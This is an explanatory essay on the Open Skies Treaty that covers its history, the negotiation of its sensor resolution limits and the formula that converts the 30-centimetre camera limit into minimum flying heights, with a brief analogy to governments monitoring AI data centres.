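# Negotiated sensor resolution limits in the Open Skies Treaty, and what they suggest for monitoring AI facilities

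## What the Open Skies Treaty permits and what its sensor limits are

The Treaty on Open Skies lets member states fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and record what is on the ground. The United States, Canada and 22 European states signed it in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, and it entered into force on 1 January 2002. It had 34 members in 2018 and has 32 now, because the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

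The treaty opens each member's entire territory to observation flights, and no member may close a base, laboratory or factory to them because the work there is secret. But it limits how much detail the aircraft's sensors may record. A camera, for example, may not distinguish objects less than 30 centimetres apart.

The signatories' aims in the preamble, reproduced in full in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), are to increase openness about military activities, help monitor arms control agreements and prevent conflicts. They also envisage a later use in environmental protection. The United States and Russia stood to learn little from the flights because they already had reconnaissance satellites. States without satellites stood to gain more, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *The Open Skies Treaty*, a September 2000 report to the US Congress. John Hawes,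 the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that most participants would be getting hard information of this kind for the first time.

Once the flights began, members took part for different reasons. Hartwig Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, lists the Baltic states, Finland, Norway, Poland and Ukraine among those that mainly wanted the images. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg valued the cooperation for its own sake, and accepted flights over their own territory without conducting any.

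### From the 1955 proposal to the treaty

The idea goes back to a 1955 summit of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France in Geneva. On 21 July, President Dwight Eisenhower read out his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments and open their territory to each other's aerial photography. He put no limit on what the photographs might show. Each country could take all the pictures it chose and carry them home to study.

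In *Open Skies*, Jane Boulden (1990) traces the proposal to a panel of advisers who wanted to test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, at first sounded receptive. Later that day, Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, told Eisenhower that he disagreed with Bulganin and, by Eisenhower's account, called the idea "nothing more than a bald espionage plot against the USSR".

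Over the next months, the Soviets also objected that the plan reduced no weapons and left out American bases in other countries. Bulganin added that both countries were so large that either could hide anything it liked from aircraft. A limit on photographic detail might have eased the fear of espionage, but it would not have addressed the complaint about weapons, and it would have strengthened Bulganin's point about concealment.

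President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal on 12 May 1989, in a speech at Texas A&M University. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Revives Ike's 'Open Skies' Proposal*, he suggested that the other members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact open their territory along with the two superpowers. Like Eisenhower's advisers, he presented the offer as a test, saying that Soviet willingness to accept it "would reveal their commitment to change".

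Negotiations on the treaty began in February 1990. The Warsaw Pact dissolved before they ended, so the treaty became an agreement among individual states. The two sides had bargained over its sensor limits for two years.

The treaty took almost ten more years to enter into force. It needed 20 ratifications, including those of every state with an annual quota of eight or more flights. Russia and Belarus, which share a quota, could therefore delay the treaty for everyone else. According to the Congressional Research Service, reports at the time attributed their delay to concerns about cost.

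### One flight, step by step

Under the treaty, the observing party is the state that requests and conducts a flight, and the observed party is the state it flies over. The observing party must notify the observed party and, at the same time, all other members at least 72 hours before it expects to arrive. The notice covers the airport of arrival, the aircraft, the names of the crew and the approximate length of the flight, but it need not include the route.

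The observed party acknowledges the notice within 24 hours and may reply that it will supply the aircraft itself, a right that members call the taxi option. If the observing party brings its own aircraft, the observed party checks on arrival that the sensor covers are in place. Nobody can remove or operate them from inside the aircraft, so the crew cannot take pictures on the way in. The observed party may then inspect the aircraft and its sensors.

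The observing party submits its mission plan, which gives the route and flying heights, only after it reaches the airfield where the flight will start. The observed party then has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. It may propose changes because of weather, airfield conditions or a breach of the treaty's rules. If the two sides have not agreed within eight hours of submission, the observing party may cancel the flight, which then does not count against any party's quota.

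The flight may begin no earlier than 24 hours after the observing party submits its plan, and it must end within 96 hours of the team's expected time of arrival. A team that submits its plan on landing therefore has a window of about three days for the flight. The aircraft flies straight between the declared points, in the declared order. It may not circle over a place or cross its own track unless both parties agree, which keeps the observing party from lingering over a single site. Monitors from the observed party are on board. The crew may not transmit any data during the flight, and afterwards both parties sign a report that goes to every member.

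The 24 hours between plan and take-off limit what the observing party can find, however good its cameras are. Spitzer considers the interval long enough for the observed party to alert its high-security sites and cover sensitive equipment. The Congressional Research Service judged it too short for hiding large formations of troops. Both can be right, because covering a launcher takes much less time than hiding a division.

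The observing party may choose any point on the observed party's territory, including areas that the observed party has declared hazardous to aircraft, such as firing ranges. If it chooses a hazardous area, the observed party must describe the hazard, suspend the activity or propose another height, route or time. Under the treaty text that the Government of Canada publishes, no change to the plan may rule out the observation of any point. The aircraft must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty.

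### Quotas

Each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may conduct. A member's active quota may not exceed its passive quota, so a state that wants to conduct many flights must also be open to many. Passive quotas roughly follow the size of the country. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, Russia and Belarus together 42, Germany 12, and Portugal two.

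The treaty also limits a state's annual flights over any one member to half of the state's own active quota or half of that member's passive quota, whichever is less. With a full active quota of 12, Germany could therefore fly over Russia and Belarus at most six times a year. The United States could do so up to 21 times.

Each autumn the members divide up the following year's flights, and requests for popular destinations exceed the flights available. In the first distribution, the United States received eight flights over Russia and Belarus and one over Ukraine, which it shared with Canada. Germany received three over Russia and Belarus and one over Ukraine. Only Russia and Belarus asked to fly over the United States, requesting four flights. For the first few years, no member had to accept more than three quarters of its passive quota. This limit was 31 flights for the United States and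 nine for Germany.

By 2017 the members were conducting about 100 flights a year, by Spitzer's count. Russia used its full quota of 42 flights, which covered 28 NATO states and included seven flights over the United States. The United States flew 16 times over Russia and Belarus. NATO members had agreed not to fly over one another. At this rate, flights observe any given place a few times a year at most, which is often enough to monitor missile sites, airfields and barracks, which take months to change, but not to track fast movements.

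### The four sensors and their limits

Article IV of the treaty allows four categories of sensor and sets a limit for each.

| Sensor | What it records | Finest ground resolution allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Film cameras (panoramic and framing) | Still photographs in daylight | 30 centimetres |
| Video cameras | Moving pictures, shown on board as the aircraft flies | 30 centimetres |
| Infrared line scanner | An image of the ground built from the heat it gives off, by day or night | 50 centimetres |
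| Synthetic aperture radar | An image built from radar echoes, through cloud and in darkness | 3 metres |

The treaty defines ground resolution as the smallest distance on the ground at which two neighbouring objects still appear separate. A smaller number means a sharper picture, so "no better than 30 centimetres" limits sharpness. At that limit, two crates half a metre apart would appear separate, while two crates ten centimetres apart would blur into one shape. A bright object narrower than 30 centimetres can still leave a spot on the film, but an analyst could learn little from the spot's shape.

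Cameras capture finer detail the closer they are to the ground, so the resolution limit for the cameras and the infrared scanner in effect sets how low the aircraft may fly. The members determine the exact minimum height for each camera by photographing a target of black and white bars.

The negotiators chose the resolution limit for cameras with particular objects in mind. American officials told the Senate in 1992 that the sensors would let an analyst recognise major pieces of military equipment and tell a tank from a truck, but in most cases would not reveal the tank's model or technical details. The Congressional Research Service also quotes a statement from the same hearing that the flights could establish the presence "but not the detailed composition" of major forces. Spitzer describes much the same aim and gives a tank's antenna as an example of what was to stay hidden. These are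 statements of intention, and the officials made theirs while asking the Senate to approve the treaty, ten years before its first flights.

Article IV limits the equipment an aircraft can carry and the kinds of information it can gather, as well as the resolution of its sensors. Each sensor must be of a kind that all members can buy, which rules out the best military equipment. An aircraft may carry only one infrared scanner and one radar. The treaty also bans collecting electronic signals, except those the permitted sensors and the aircraft need to work, so no one may use a flight to listen to radio traffic.

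### The Open Skies Consultative Commission

The members run the treaty through the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC), a Vienna body on which they all sit. The OSCC distributes the quotas, considers complaints about compliance, settles disputes over the treaty's meaning and decides on applications from new members. It can also approve new categories of sensor or change the limits on existing ones. These changes are not amendments under the treaty, so national parliaments do not need to ratify them.

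The OSCC decides by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection by any member. A state that accepted the flights because of the 30-centimetre limit can therefore block any attempt to lower it. But any member can also use its objection for an unrelated quarrel. Spitzer recounts that the OSCC could make no decisions from January 2011 to July 2012 because Greece and Turkey disagreed over how the agenda should mention an application by Cyprus. In 2018 there were no observation flights under the quotas because Georgia had refused to approve any distribution that included a Russian flight over its territory. The members reached agreement only in October, for the following year.

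The Soviet Union rejected unlimited aerial photography in 1955, but in 1992 Russia signed a treaty that opened its whole territory to cameras of limited resolution. The resolution limit may not explain the change. By then the Cold War had ended, and satellites had been photographing the United States and the Soviet Union for decades. The treaty also gave the observed party other protections, including advance notice and the right to supply the aircraft.

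Can a limit on sensor detail make observation acceptable to a state that would otherwise refuse it? This question now also applies to AI data centres, the large buildings full of computers where developers train and run AI systems. Governments may want to check what a rival is doing in such a building, while the rival has secrets there that it will not show. The treaty was not designed for this purpose, so whatever its limits suggest about AI facilities rests on analogy.

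## How the limits were negotiated between 1990 and 1992

In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the US secretary of state, James Baker, endorsed the idea of an Open Skies treaty and called for an international conference on it. NATO's members settled their position in December, in a paper called "Basic Elements". According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for the US Congress, they proposed that each state open its whole territory, with exceptions only for flight safety and international law, and that the observing party bring its own aircraft. The aircraft could carry any sensor except equipment that intercepts radio and other signals.

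The United States also had secrets to protect, and the treaty would open its mainland to extensive foreign observation from the air for the first time. In *Open Skies: A Cooperative Approach to Military Transparency and Confidence Building* (2004), Pál Dunay and Hartwig Spitzer report that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies estimated that the country could tolerate one Warsaw Pact flight a week, announced well in advance, without unacceptable risk to sensitive programmes. The United States later offered to accept about 52 flights a year, the same rate.

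### The opening positions

The first conference met in Ottawa in February 1990. The 23 participating states issued a communiqué that promised "maximum possible openness and minimum restrictions" and reciprocal, equitable rules. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the two sides understood openness and equality differently. The Americans took openness to mean access to territory and freedom to choose sensors, while the Soviets took it to mean sharing the equipment and the images. The Americans thought equality meant the same rules for everyone, while the Soviets thought it meant that no state should be able to see more than another.

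The draft treaty that the Western states presented in Budapest that spring listed optical and electronic cameras, several kinds of infrared sensor, radar, spectrometers, air samplers, magnetometers and instruments for measuring gravity. Until then, the Soviets had wanted only cameras of a standard type. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Objections Cloud Optimism for Early Accord on ‘Open Skies’*, Western officials said at the end of the Ottawa talks that Moscow wanted simpler sensors so that NATO's better technology would give it no advantage. NATO wanted sensors that could gather detailed information at night and in storms.

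The Ottawa communiqué helped NATO on this point because it called for equipment that could serve the treaty's goals "in all circumstances", which cameras that need daylight and a clear sky could not do. In Budapest the Soviets accepted synthetic aperture radar with a resolution no finer than 10 metres, and proposed a limit of 30 centimetres for cameras. They argued that these limits were sufficient for the treaty's purposes and that finer detail would begin to harm national security.

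In *Open Skies: Facilitating the Many Dimensions of Transparency*, Jack Allentuck of Brookhaven National Laboratory compared the early proposals with the signed treaty.

| Sensor | NATO's proposal | Soviet proposal | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 7.5 centimetres | 30 centimetres | 30 centimetres |
| Infrared line scanner | 50 centimetres | None | 50 centimetres |
| Synthetic aperture radar | 3 metres | 10 metres | 3 metres |
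| Air samplers, magnetometers, gravity instruments | Allowed | None | Excluded |

The Office of Technology Assessment gives NATO's figure for cameras as 15 centimetres. Specialists commonly state resolution in two ways, one of which gives a number twice as large as the other, so both sources may be describing the same proposal.

The negotiators adopted the Soviet figure for cameras and NATO's figures for radar and infrared, rather than choosing a value between the two sides' proposals for any sensor.

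### Where the numbers came from

The 30-centimetre figure for cameras was older than the Open Skies talks. Dunay and Spitzer learned from an officer in Stockholm that it had come up in 1984 and 1985, at talks in Vienna on reducing troops in Europe, as an adequate limit for aerial inspections. It also suited a treaty meant to show the presence of forces without revealing their technical details. Allentuck explains that an analyst could use pictures at this resolution to tell an American M1 tank from an M60, which differs in size and shape, but not to distinguish the many similar Russian tank models or different kinds of artillery. If he is right, the limit hid more about Soviet tanks than about American ones. The members later decided to measure camera resolution in a way that made the limit coarser than many observers had expected.

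The 3-metre limit for radar came from American caution as much as Soviet. Radars with 1-metre resolution already existed, but COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated controls on exports to communist countries, restricted their sale. Allentuck adds that the United States did not want Russian aircraft to fly over North America with a 1-metre radar. NATO's opening figure was therefore already a compromise between the Americans' wish for detailed images and their reluctance to let Russia collect them.

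In August 1990, Baker and Shevardnadze agreed that the sensors must be able to work in all weather. In practice this meant radar, the only sensor under discussion that could form images through cloud. Moscow gave up its 10-metre figure, but even at 3 metres radar could reveal little more than large structures such as buildings, airfields and ships, and could not reliably detect a single vehicle. Dunay and Spitzer conclude that most of the observation was always going to depend on the cameras.

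Western states then insisted on the infrared line scanner because cameras are of little use in northern winters, when daylight is short and faint. Moscow agreed. The scanner works in darkness and through light haze, but not through cloud.

The treaty's category of "video cameras" was a compromise. Western states had wanted a broader category of electro-optical sensors, which record digital images with electronic detectors instead of film. The Russians objected because they were behind in this technology. American reconnaissance satellites had carried such sensors since the 1970s, while most Soviet and Russian imaging satellites still used film in the 1990s. The West accepted the narrower term because the treaty would let the Open Skies Consultative Commission add new categories later. The Russians may have objected more to Western superiority than to the technology itself, since the Office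 of Technology Assessment reports that before Budapest the Soviets had been willing to accept electro-optical cameras of a standard type.

### The attempt to close areas

The Soviet Union first tried to protect its secrets by keeping aircraft away from them. Its proposals for the Ottawa conference would have let a state exclude areas on grounds of national security and temporarily close others, such as training grounds and space launch sites, for safety. Later it also demanded that aircraft stay above 10,000 metres over nuclear power plants, chemical plants and densely populated areas.

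A senior officer of the Soviet General Staff defended the closures in an interview in March 1990. He argued that nearly every country bans flights over major cities and dangerous industrial sites, and that the Soviet Union saw no reason to exempt foreigners from such a rule. He also acknowledged that the country still had "regions that are closed in the interests of preserving state secrets", which NATO particularly wanted to see.

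A state that draws the boundary of a closed area can hide anything it puts inside. Under the first Soviet proposals, a government could have hidden a whole armoured division this way. A resolution limit obscures small details of equipment everywhere, but the division would still be visible. The 10,000-metre minimum flight altitude would have acted as an extra resolution limit over selected places.

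Even the Soviet Union's allies did not support the security exclusions. In 1990, Baker and Shevardnadze reached a compromise at Irkutsk, in Siberia. The Soviets agreed to open their entire territory, including airspace closed to ordinary traffic, and in return the observed party gained the taxi option. Dunay and Spitzer date this deal to early October and the deal on all-weather sensors to August, so either the ministers reached them separately or one of the dates is wrong.

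In the last stage of the talks, in Vienna, the negotiators replaced the remaining Soviet demands with a reference to the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules on hazardous airspace. These rules let a state mark out areas for flight safety, public safety or environmental protection, but not for national security. The change mattered greatly to the Americans, and the State Department wrote four times in its explanation of the treaty for the Senate that the term "hazardous airspace" did not permit closures on security grounds. Before the treaty entered into force, trial flights passed over the White House, the Space Shuttle launch sites at Cape Canaveral and Russian missile silos.

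Moscow also wanted the flights to cover members' military bases in other countries, such as the American bases in the Philippines. Bulganin had complained about overseas bases in 1955. NATO refused because the host countries would not be members and controlled their own airspace, and the Soviets dropped the demand late in the talks. Dunay argues in *The Treaty on Open Skies in Force* that only opponents of the treaty had reason to press this demand.

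In the explicit exchange that Dunay and Spitzer describe, Moscow gave up its closed areas for the taxi option, not for coarser sensors. The two sides bargained over sensor resolution separately and mostly settled it later.

### Unequal technology

A limit on resolution does not by itself make observers equal. Two cameras may both meet the 30-centimetre limit while one works better in poor light, covers more ground or costs far more than most states can pay. The Soviets and several East European governments therefore asked for simple, standard equipment. According to Dunay, NATO's members showed in Budapest that they were willing to address the East's technological inferiority, and the Americans made clear to Moscow how isolated it had become.

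The solution was to require that every sensor be commercially available to all members. This also suited the Americans, because the observed party would inspect the sensors before each flight, and Russian technicians could have examined any secret American sensor. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the United States was inclined to use commercial technology for this reason and was considering easing its export restrictions so that East European states could buy the sensors.

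The same study questioned whether simple equipment served the less advanced states. Poor sensors would do the superpowers little harm, while states without satellites might have gained more from a treaty that let them develop and use their own advanced sensors. The rule also did not remove every advantage. Allentuck points out that the observing party alone chooses the route, so a state that knows where to look will learn more from the same camera.

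The Soviets also wanted to share the images. They proposed a single processing centre, paid for by all members and open to all regardless of their contribution. "If information is not shared equally you cannot build confidence," Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov told reporters at the end of the Ottawa talks. NATO planned to share images only among allies. Its members feared that an observed country would learn from the images what could be seen from the air, improve its camouflage, and discover what the observers were looking for. The negotiators rejected the common centre but agreed that any member could obtain a copy of the images from any flight.

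The third Soviet demand concerned whose aircraft would fly. Karpov warned that someone could fit a foreign aircraft with "a tiny sensor which could collect a vast quantity of information" and that inspectors would find it very hard to detect. The Soviets proposed a common pool of aircraft and, when that found no support, proposed letting the observed party choose whose aircraft would be used. Canada and Hungary had tested the inspection procedure in January 1990, when Hungarian officials searched a Canadian transport aircraft for about four and a half hours before it flew over their country. But the two governments had agreed that the aircraft would carry no sensors, so the test could not show whether inspectors would find a hidden one.

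Karpov's objection applies to any resolution limit, which protects a state only if that state can be sure the aircraft carries nothing better than the permitted sensors. Under the taxi option, the observed party would have that assurance because it would supply both the aircraft and the sensors. The Americans accepted this option on condition that the aircraft carry all the permitted sensors, working at the resolution the treaty allowed. Otherwise the observed party could have protected itself by supplying poor cameras.

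### Why Moscow agreed

According to Allentuck, the negotiators restricted the types of sensor and their resolution to win over states that feared the flights would be too intrusive. Soviet behaviour at the talks fits this explanation. The delegation rejected most of NATO's sensor list, defended its own figures on grounds of national security and obtained the camera limit it had asked for. No Soviet offer to accept sharper cameras appears in any of these accounts.

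Dunay and Spitzer give more weight to the taxi option, which they call decisive in winning over the Soviet military. They cite no Soviet source for this judgement. Their account of the Irkutsk deal draws on a talk by Rüdiger Hartmann, who led the German delegation and so saw the Soviet position from the other side of the negotiations.

The order of events suggests that neither protection was enough without political change in Moscow. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) history of the treaty, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the principle of overflights in 1989, before the two sides had agreed on any sensor limits. In 1990 the Soviets proposed the 30-centimetre limit and secured the taxi option, but no treaty followed. By summer 1991, NATO had softened its position on sensor performance, aircraft ownership and data sharing, but Dunay and Spitzer write that the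 remaining differences still seemed impossible to bridge. In July 1991 the Office of Technology Assessment, relying on public sources, concluded that the talks had stalled and that the Soviets did not appear ready for the openness the West wanted.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power from Gorbachev and failed. When the negotiators met in Vienna in early September, the Soviet delegation had no new instructions but was confident they would arrive soon. Informal discussion turned almost entirely to possible Soviet compromises, and the delegation did not object to a proposal to finish by March 1992. Dunay and Spitzer judge that the failed coup "changed everything". NATO had made its concessions earlier, so the most visible change between July's deadlock and September's progress was in Moscow's politics.

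By Christmas 1991 the negotiators had drafted about a third of the text but had not agreed on the sensors, their resolution or the sharing of images. The Soviet Union dissolved that month, so Russia completed the sensor negotiations in early 1992. Russia was on far better terms with the West than the Soviet Union had been, but it still wanted limits on what the aircraft could record.

An earlier agreement had the same combination of causes. In 1986, at a European security conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union accepted aerial inspections of large military exercises, which it had opposed as legalised espionage until 20 days before the conference ended. The aircraft could carry no sensors, and the inspectors could bring only binoculars and hand-held cameras. Dunay and Spitzer suggest that the Soviet position changed because Gorbachev had prevailed over his opponents at home. The strict equipment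 limits were part of the agreement but do not explain why the Soviet Union accepted it when it did.

Moscow also stood to gain, because the treaty offered the only way to fly over the United States, which Soviet strategists considered very important. The treaty balanced the opening of Siberia and the Soviet Far East with the opening of the United States and Canada. NATO's members had a new reason to want access to the Soviet east, because the Soviet Union had moved some 57,000 tanks, guns and other heavy weapons east of the Urals before signing the 1990 treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe. That treaty's inspectors could not go there.

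Among the other terms, Moscow gained longer notice of flights but accepted many more of them. The Soviets had at one point asked for 48 hours' notice, against NATO's offer of 16, and the treaty gives the observed party 72. They had also proposed 16 flights a year over the whole Soviet Union, but Russia and Belarus alone accepted 42. The increase may be a sign that the sensor limits reassured Moscow, since a government that feared a serious loss of secrets from each flight would hardly have agreed to so many. It may equally reflect how much less Moscow feared the West by 1992.

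The sensor limits, in the text since 1992 along with the taxi option, did not reassure everyone in Russia. *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) reports that strong opposition in the Russian military, which still feared espionage, helped delay ratification until 2001. A deadlock between parliament and President Boris Yeltsin delayed it further. By the time Russia ratified the treaty, its leaders had come to see the flights as a cheap way to obtain information about other countries.

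## How 30 centimetres becomes a minimum flying height

The 30-centimetre limit applies to the detail in a photograph, which nobody can check until technicians have developed the film. By then, a camera that was too sharp would already have recorded what the observed party wanted to hide. The members therefore convert the limit into a minimum height above ground (Hmin) at which the crew may use each camera, because monitors on board can check the aircraft's height during the flight.

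### What the treaty left open

In the text that the Government of Canada publishes, Article II defines ground resolution only in words, as the smallest distance at which neighbouring objects still look separate. It does not specify whether that distance runs from edge to edge or from centre to centre, how strongly the objects must stand out from the background, or who decides whether they look separate.

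A technical annex answered some of these questions, and *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reproduces it. Examiners photograph a calibration target, a panel of dark and light bars of known widths, and look for the narrowest bar they can still see as separate. The width of that single bar is the camera's ground resolution. The treaty already contained this rule when the states signed it in March 1992.

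The annex left the OSCC to decide how to get from this reading to a minimum height, and at what contrast between dark and light a camera had to meet the limit. The OSCC had to decide both before 30 June 1992 and choose a contrast ratio between 1.6 to 1 and 4 to 1. It chose 2.3 to 1 in its Decision Three, adopted on 29 June. The Dutch government's treaty series, Tractatenblad, prints the English text of the decision in *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim* (2002).

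Engineers usually express contrast as modulation, which is the contrast ratio minus one, divided by the ratio plus one. Modulation is 0 when dark and light look the same, and it approaches 1 as the dark areas become completely black. A ratio of 2.3 to 1 gives a modulation of 0.4.

The choice of contrast mattered because any camera can separate finer bars when they are black on white than when they are dark grey on light grey. Under the formula the members adopted, every minimum height would be about 54 per cent greater at the highest contrast the annex allowed than at the lowest. The value they chose gives heights about 28 per cent above the lowest possible and 17 per cent below the highest. When the signatories agreed on 30 centimetres in March, they had not yet settled how low a given camera could be flown.

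### Bar width, ground resolved distance and pixel size

Specialists in aerial photography usually state resolution as ground resolved distance, the width of one dark bar plus one light gap. A camera that can just separate 30-centimetre bars set 30 centimetres apart has a ground resolved distance of 60 centimetres. The treaty's figure is therefore half what most specialists would give for the same picture.

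Hartwig Spitzer and Rafael Wiemker describe the measurement in a chapter of a 2004 book on Open Skies. Citing a 1994 conference paper by D. G. Armstrong, they report that many participants were disappointed that the images would be much poorer than they had expected. Although the annex the states had signed contained the single-bar rule, these participants had probably read the 30 centimetres in Article IV in its usual sense. That reading would have allowed cameras to separate 15-centimetre bars and fly at about half the height.

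The images were still good enough to show military vehicles. Spitzer and Wiemker print a satellite picture of a vehicle depot at Tiraspol in Moldova. The picture has a ground resolved distance of about 2 metres, more than three times as coarse as the treaty's limit, but military trucks are recognisable in it, some with towed artillery.

Some authors instead state the limit as a pixel size, or ground sampled distance, which is the width of the patch of ground that one point of a digital image covers. In a 2018 paper, Spitzer gave the limit as a ground sampled distance of 30 centimetres and quoted the single-bar rule in a footnote. He also wrote that the limit matched the resolution of the most advanced commercial satellites, whose operators commonly advertise pixel size.

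Pixel size and bar width are different measures. Suppose the bars and the pixels are both 30 centimetres wide. If they line up, each pixel is entirely black or white, and the bars are clear. If they are offset by half a pixel, each pixel covers equal parts of black and white, and the pattern becomes an even grey. An appendix to the 2004 book gives figures for an ideal sensor with 30-centimetre pixels.

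| Width of each bar | Contrast remaining in the image | Can an analyst separate the bars? |
|---|---|---|
| 42 centimetres | 81 per cent | Reliably |
| 30 centimetres | 64 per cent | Probably |
| 21 centimetres | 37 per cent | Possibly |
| 15 centimetres | None | No |

By the same calculation, a sensor needs pixels of about 21 centimetres to separate 30-centimetre bars reliably. Real sensors perform worse than this calculation assumes because of their lenses, their detectors and the atmosphere. As a rough guide, the appendix equates a 30-centimetre pixel with a ground resolved distance of 60 centimetres, which is equivalent to the treaty's limit. But the first Open Skies cameras used film, which has no pixels, so the comparison is only approximate.

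Bright objects smaller than the resolution limit can still show up in an image. The appendix includes an airborne image of a sports field with pixels about 70 centimetres wide. The white lines on the field are only about 10 centimetres wide, but they are partly visible because they are much brighter than the grass.

### Reading the calibration target

The treaty lets each state build its own calibration target, but each group of bars on it must contain at least two black bars with a white bar between them, all of the same width. The contrast between black and white must be at least 5 to 1.

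Germany's target consists of aluminium sheets that fold up for transport, painted with 19 pairs of black bars. The bars range in width from 50 centimetres down to 6.25 centimetres. Those in each pair are 0.891 times as wide as those in the pair before, so the width halves every six pairs. Two large panels, one black and one white, are for measuring contrast.

The aircraft flies over the target at least five times, in daylight and clear air. Members do this at certification, the joint examination that every type of observation aircraft must pass. Ten inspectors from different countries then examine the developed negative on a lit surface through a magnifier. Each inspector picks the narrowest pair of bars they can just see as two. The result is the average of eight estimates, excluding the highest and lowest.

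Averaging helps because the bar widths change in fairly large steps. On the German target, the pairs closest to the 30-centimetre limit are about 31.5 and 28.1 centimetres wide. If all the inspectors chose the next narrower pair, the minimum height would rise by about 12 per cent.

A computer could also read the target. In a test described in the appendix, a video camera on the German aircraft took a picture from 900 metres. The narrowest pair of bars that a person could still see as separate was the tenth, with bars 17.7 centimetres wide. A program compared the picture with a mathematical model of the target and calculated a pixel size of 17.3 centimetres, to within a millimetre. The appendix treats this pixel size as equivalent to the bar width, and on that basis the two readings agree closely. But one picture cannot show how well inspectors agree in general.

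The appendix says a computer is likely to give more objective and repeatable results, but recommends using one only as a supplement to readings by eye. It suggests members may trust a reading by eye because it is simple and their own inspectors can make it.

### The formula

The technicians also have to measure the target's contrast as it appears on the film. Because film does not darken in direct proportion to the light it receives, they expose a strip of it to 21 known amounts of light before the flight and measure how dark each exposure makes it. They use this scale to work out how much light reached the film from the black and white parts of the target. The ratio between the two amounts, C, gives the measured modulation, K = (C − 1) ÷ (C + 1).

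Decision Three then gives the minimum height. With its symbols slightly simplified, the formula is:

**Hmin = the average, over all n passes, of H × (30 ÷ L) × (0.4 ÷ K)^0.45**

- Hmin is the minimum height above ground, in metres.
- n is the number of passes over the target, at least five.
- H is the aircraft's height above ground, in metres, when it photographed the target.
- L is the ground resolution that the inspectors read from the negative, in centimetres.
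- K is the modulation measured on the negative.
- 30 is the resolution limit in centimetres, and 0.4 is the agreed modulation.
- 0.45 is an agreed exponent, which according to Spitzer and Wiemker came from laboratory tests of several camera lenses.

The term 30 ÷ L adjusts the height for resolution, on the assumption that a camera's ground resolution changes in proportion to its height, so a camera twice as high can separate only bars twice as wide. The term with K adjusts for contrast, which has a weaker effect than resolution because the exponent is less than one. If the measured modulation halves while L stays the same, the minimum height rises by about 37 per cent.

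Suppose an aircraft photographs the target from 2,000 metres. The inspectors read a ground resolution of 28 centimetres, and the target's measured modulation is 0.6. Resolution alone would give a minimum height of 2,000 × 30 ÷ 28, or about 2,143 metres. But the target had more contrast than the agreed value of 0.4, which made its bars easier to separate. Multiplying by the contrast term, (0.4 ÷ 0.6)^0.45, or about 0.833, lowers the minimum height to about 1,785 metres.

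The correction lowers the minimum height because the camera would resolve less detail on a target of the agreed contrast. From 2,000 metres it would separate bars no narrower than about 33.6 centimetres, so the aircraft may fly lower before the camera reaches the 30-centimetre limit. The examiners repeat the calculation for each pass and average the results.

### What a better camera gains

Now suppose another aircraft has a sharper lens, which resolves 20 centimetres from 2,000 metres at a modulation of 0.4. The contrast term is then 1, so the minimum height is 2,000 × 30 ÷ 20, or 3,000 metres. From that height the sharper camera can separate 30-centimetre bars, as the other camera can from 1,785 metres.

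The sharper camera does cover a wider strip of ground from its greater height. With a 74-degree field of view, the strip is about one and a half times as wide as the aircraft's height above the ground, so it is about 2.7 kilometres wide from 1,785 metres and about 4.5 kilometres wide from 3,000 metres.

Film has a similar effect, so the members certify each combination of lens, filter and film separately. The 2004 book lists the combinations that passed in 2002. Hungary's camera had to stay above 1,972 metres with one Kodak film and above 2,993 metres with another. The strip it covered at those heights widened from 3 to 4.5 kilometres. An American panoramic camera, which sweeps from side to side, had minimum heights between 4,834 and 10,814 metres, depending mainly on the film. At 10,814 metres it covered a strip almost 23 kilometres wide.

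Engineers usually try to make a camera as sharp as possible. *When Better Resolution Is Not Good* (1996), by S. P. Simmons of the US Air Force, explains that under the treaty they worked to achieve exactly the permitted resolution in changing flight and weather conditions. A picture sharper than 30 centimetres breaks the treaty, while a coarser one lacks detail that the observing party is entitled to record.

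The Russian Foreign Ministry said that the same 30-centimetre limit applied to film and digital cameras, so Russia could not get more detailed images by using digital ones. It was replying to an interviewer who suggested that digital cameras gave Russia "sharper eyes", a common suspicion about new equipment. The ministry was defending its own aircraft, but its answer follows from the formula as long as the examiners have measured the camera correctly.

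The treaty also limits coverage to 50 kilometres on each side of the flight path, but the cameras covered much less. According to the appendix, the negotiators could instead have set flying heights to limit the width of ground each camera photographed. It infers that they expected flights to examine known sites rather than search large areas for unknown ones.

### From height above ground to altitude

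The minimum height is a distance above the ground, but an aircraft's altimeter measures air pressure and converts it into an altitude above sea level. The members agreed on how to convert between height and altitude two years after signing the treaty, in the Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994).

Flight planners first find the highest ground directly beneath each leg of the route and add the minimum height. They then correct for temperature, because altimeters are calibrated for a standard atmosphere and in colder air the aircraft is lower than the altimeter shows. The correction is 1/288 of the altitude for each degree of difference from the standard temperature.

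If the camera's minimum height is 1,785 metres and the route crosses a 300-metre hill, the aircraft must fly at an altitude of 2,085 metres. If the forecast temperature is 10 degrees below standard, the altimeter must show about 2,157 metres. Where pilots set their altimeters to standard air pressure, the planners also correct for the local pressure, at about 8 metres for each hectopascal of difference. They use weather forecasts for both corrections, so an error in the forecast causes an error in the height.

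Uneven terrain usually makes the pictures coarser than the limit. Over a plain 200 metres below the top of the hill, the same camera resolves about 33 centimetres. But the planners consider only the ground directly beneath the aircraft, so if a mountainside rises beside the route, the camera may be closer to it than the minimum height and record finer detail than the treaty allows. An observed party that expects this may propose changes to the mission plan.

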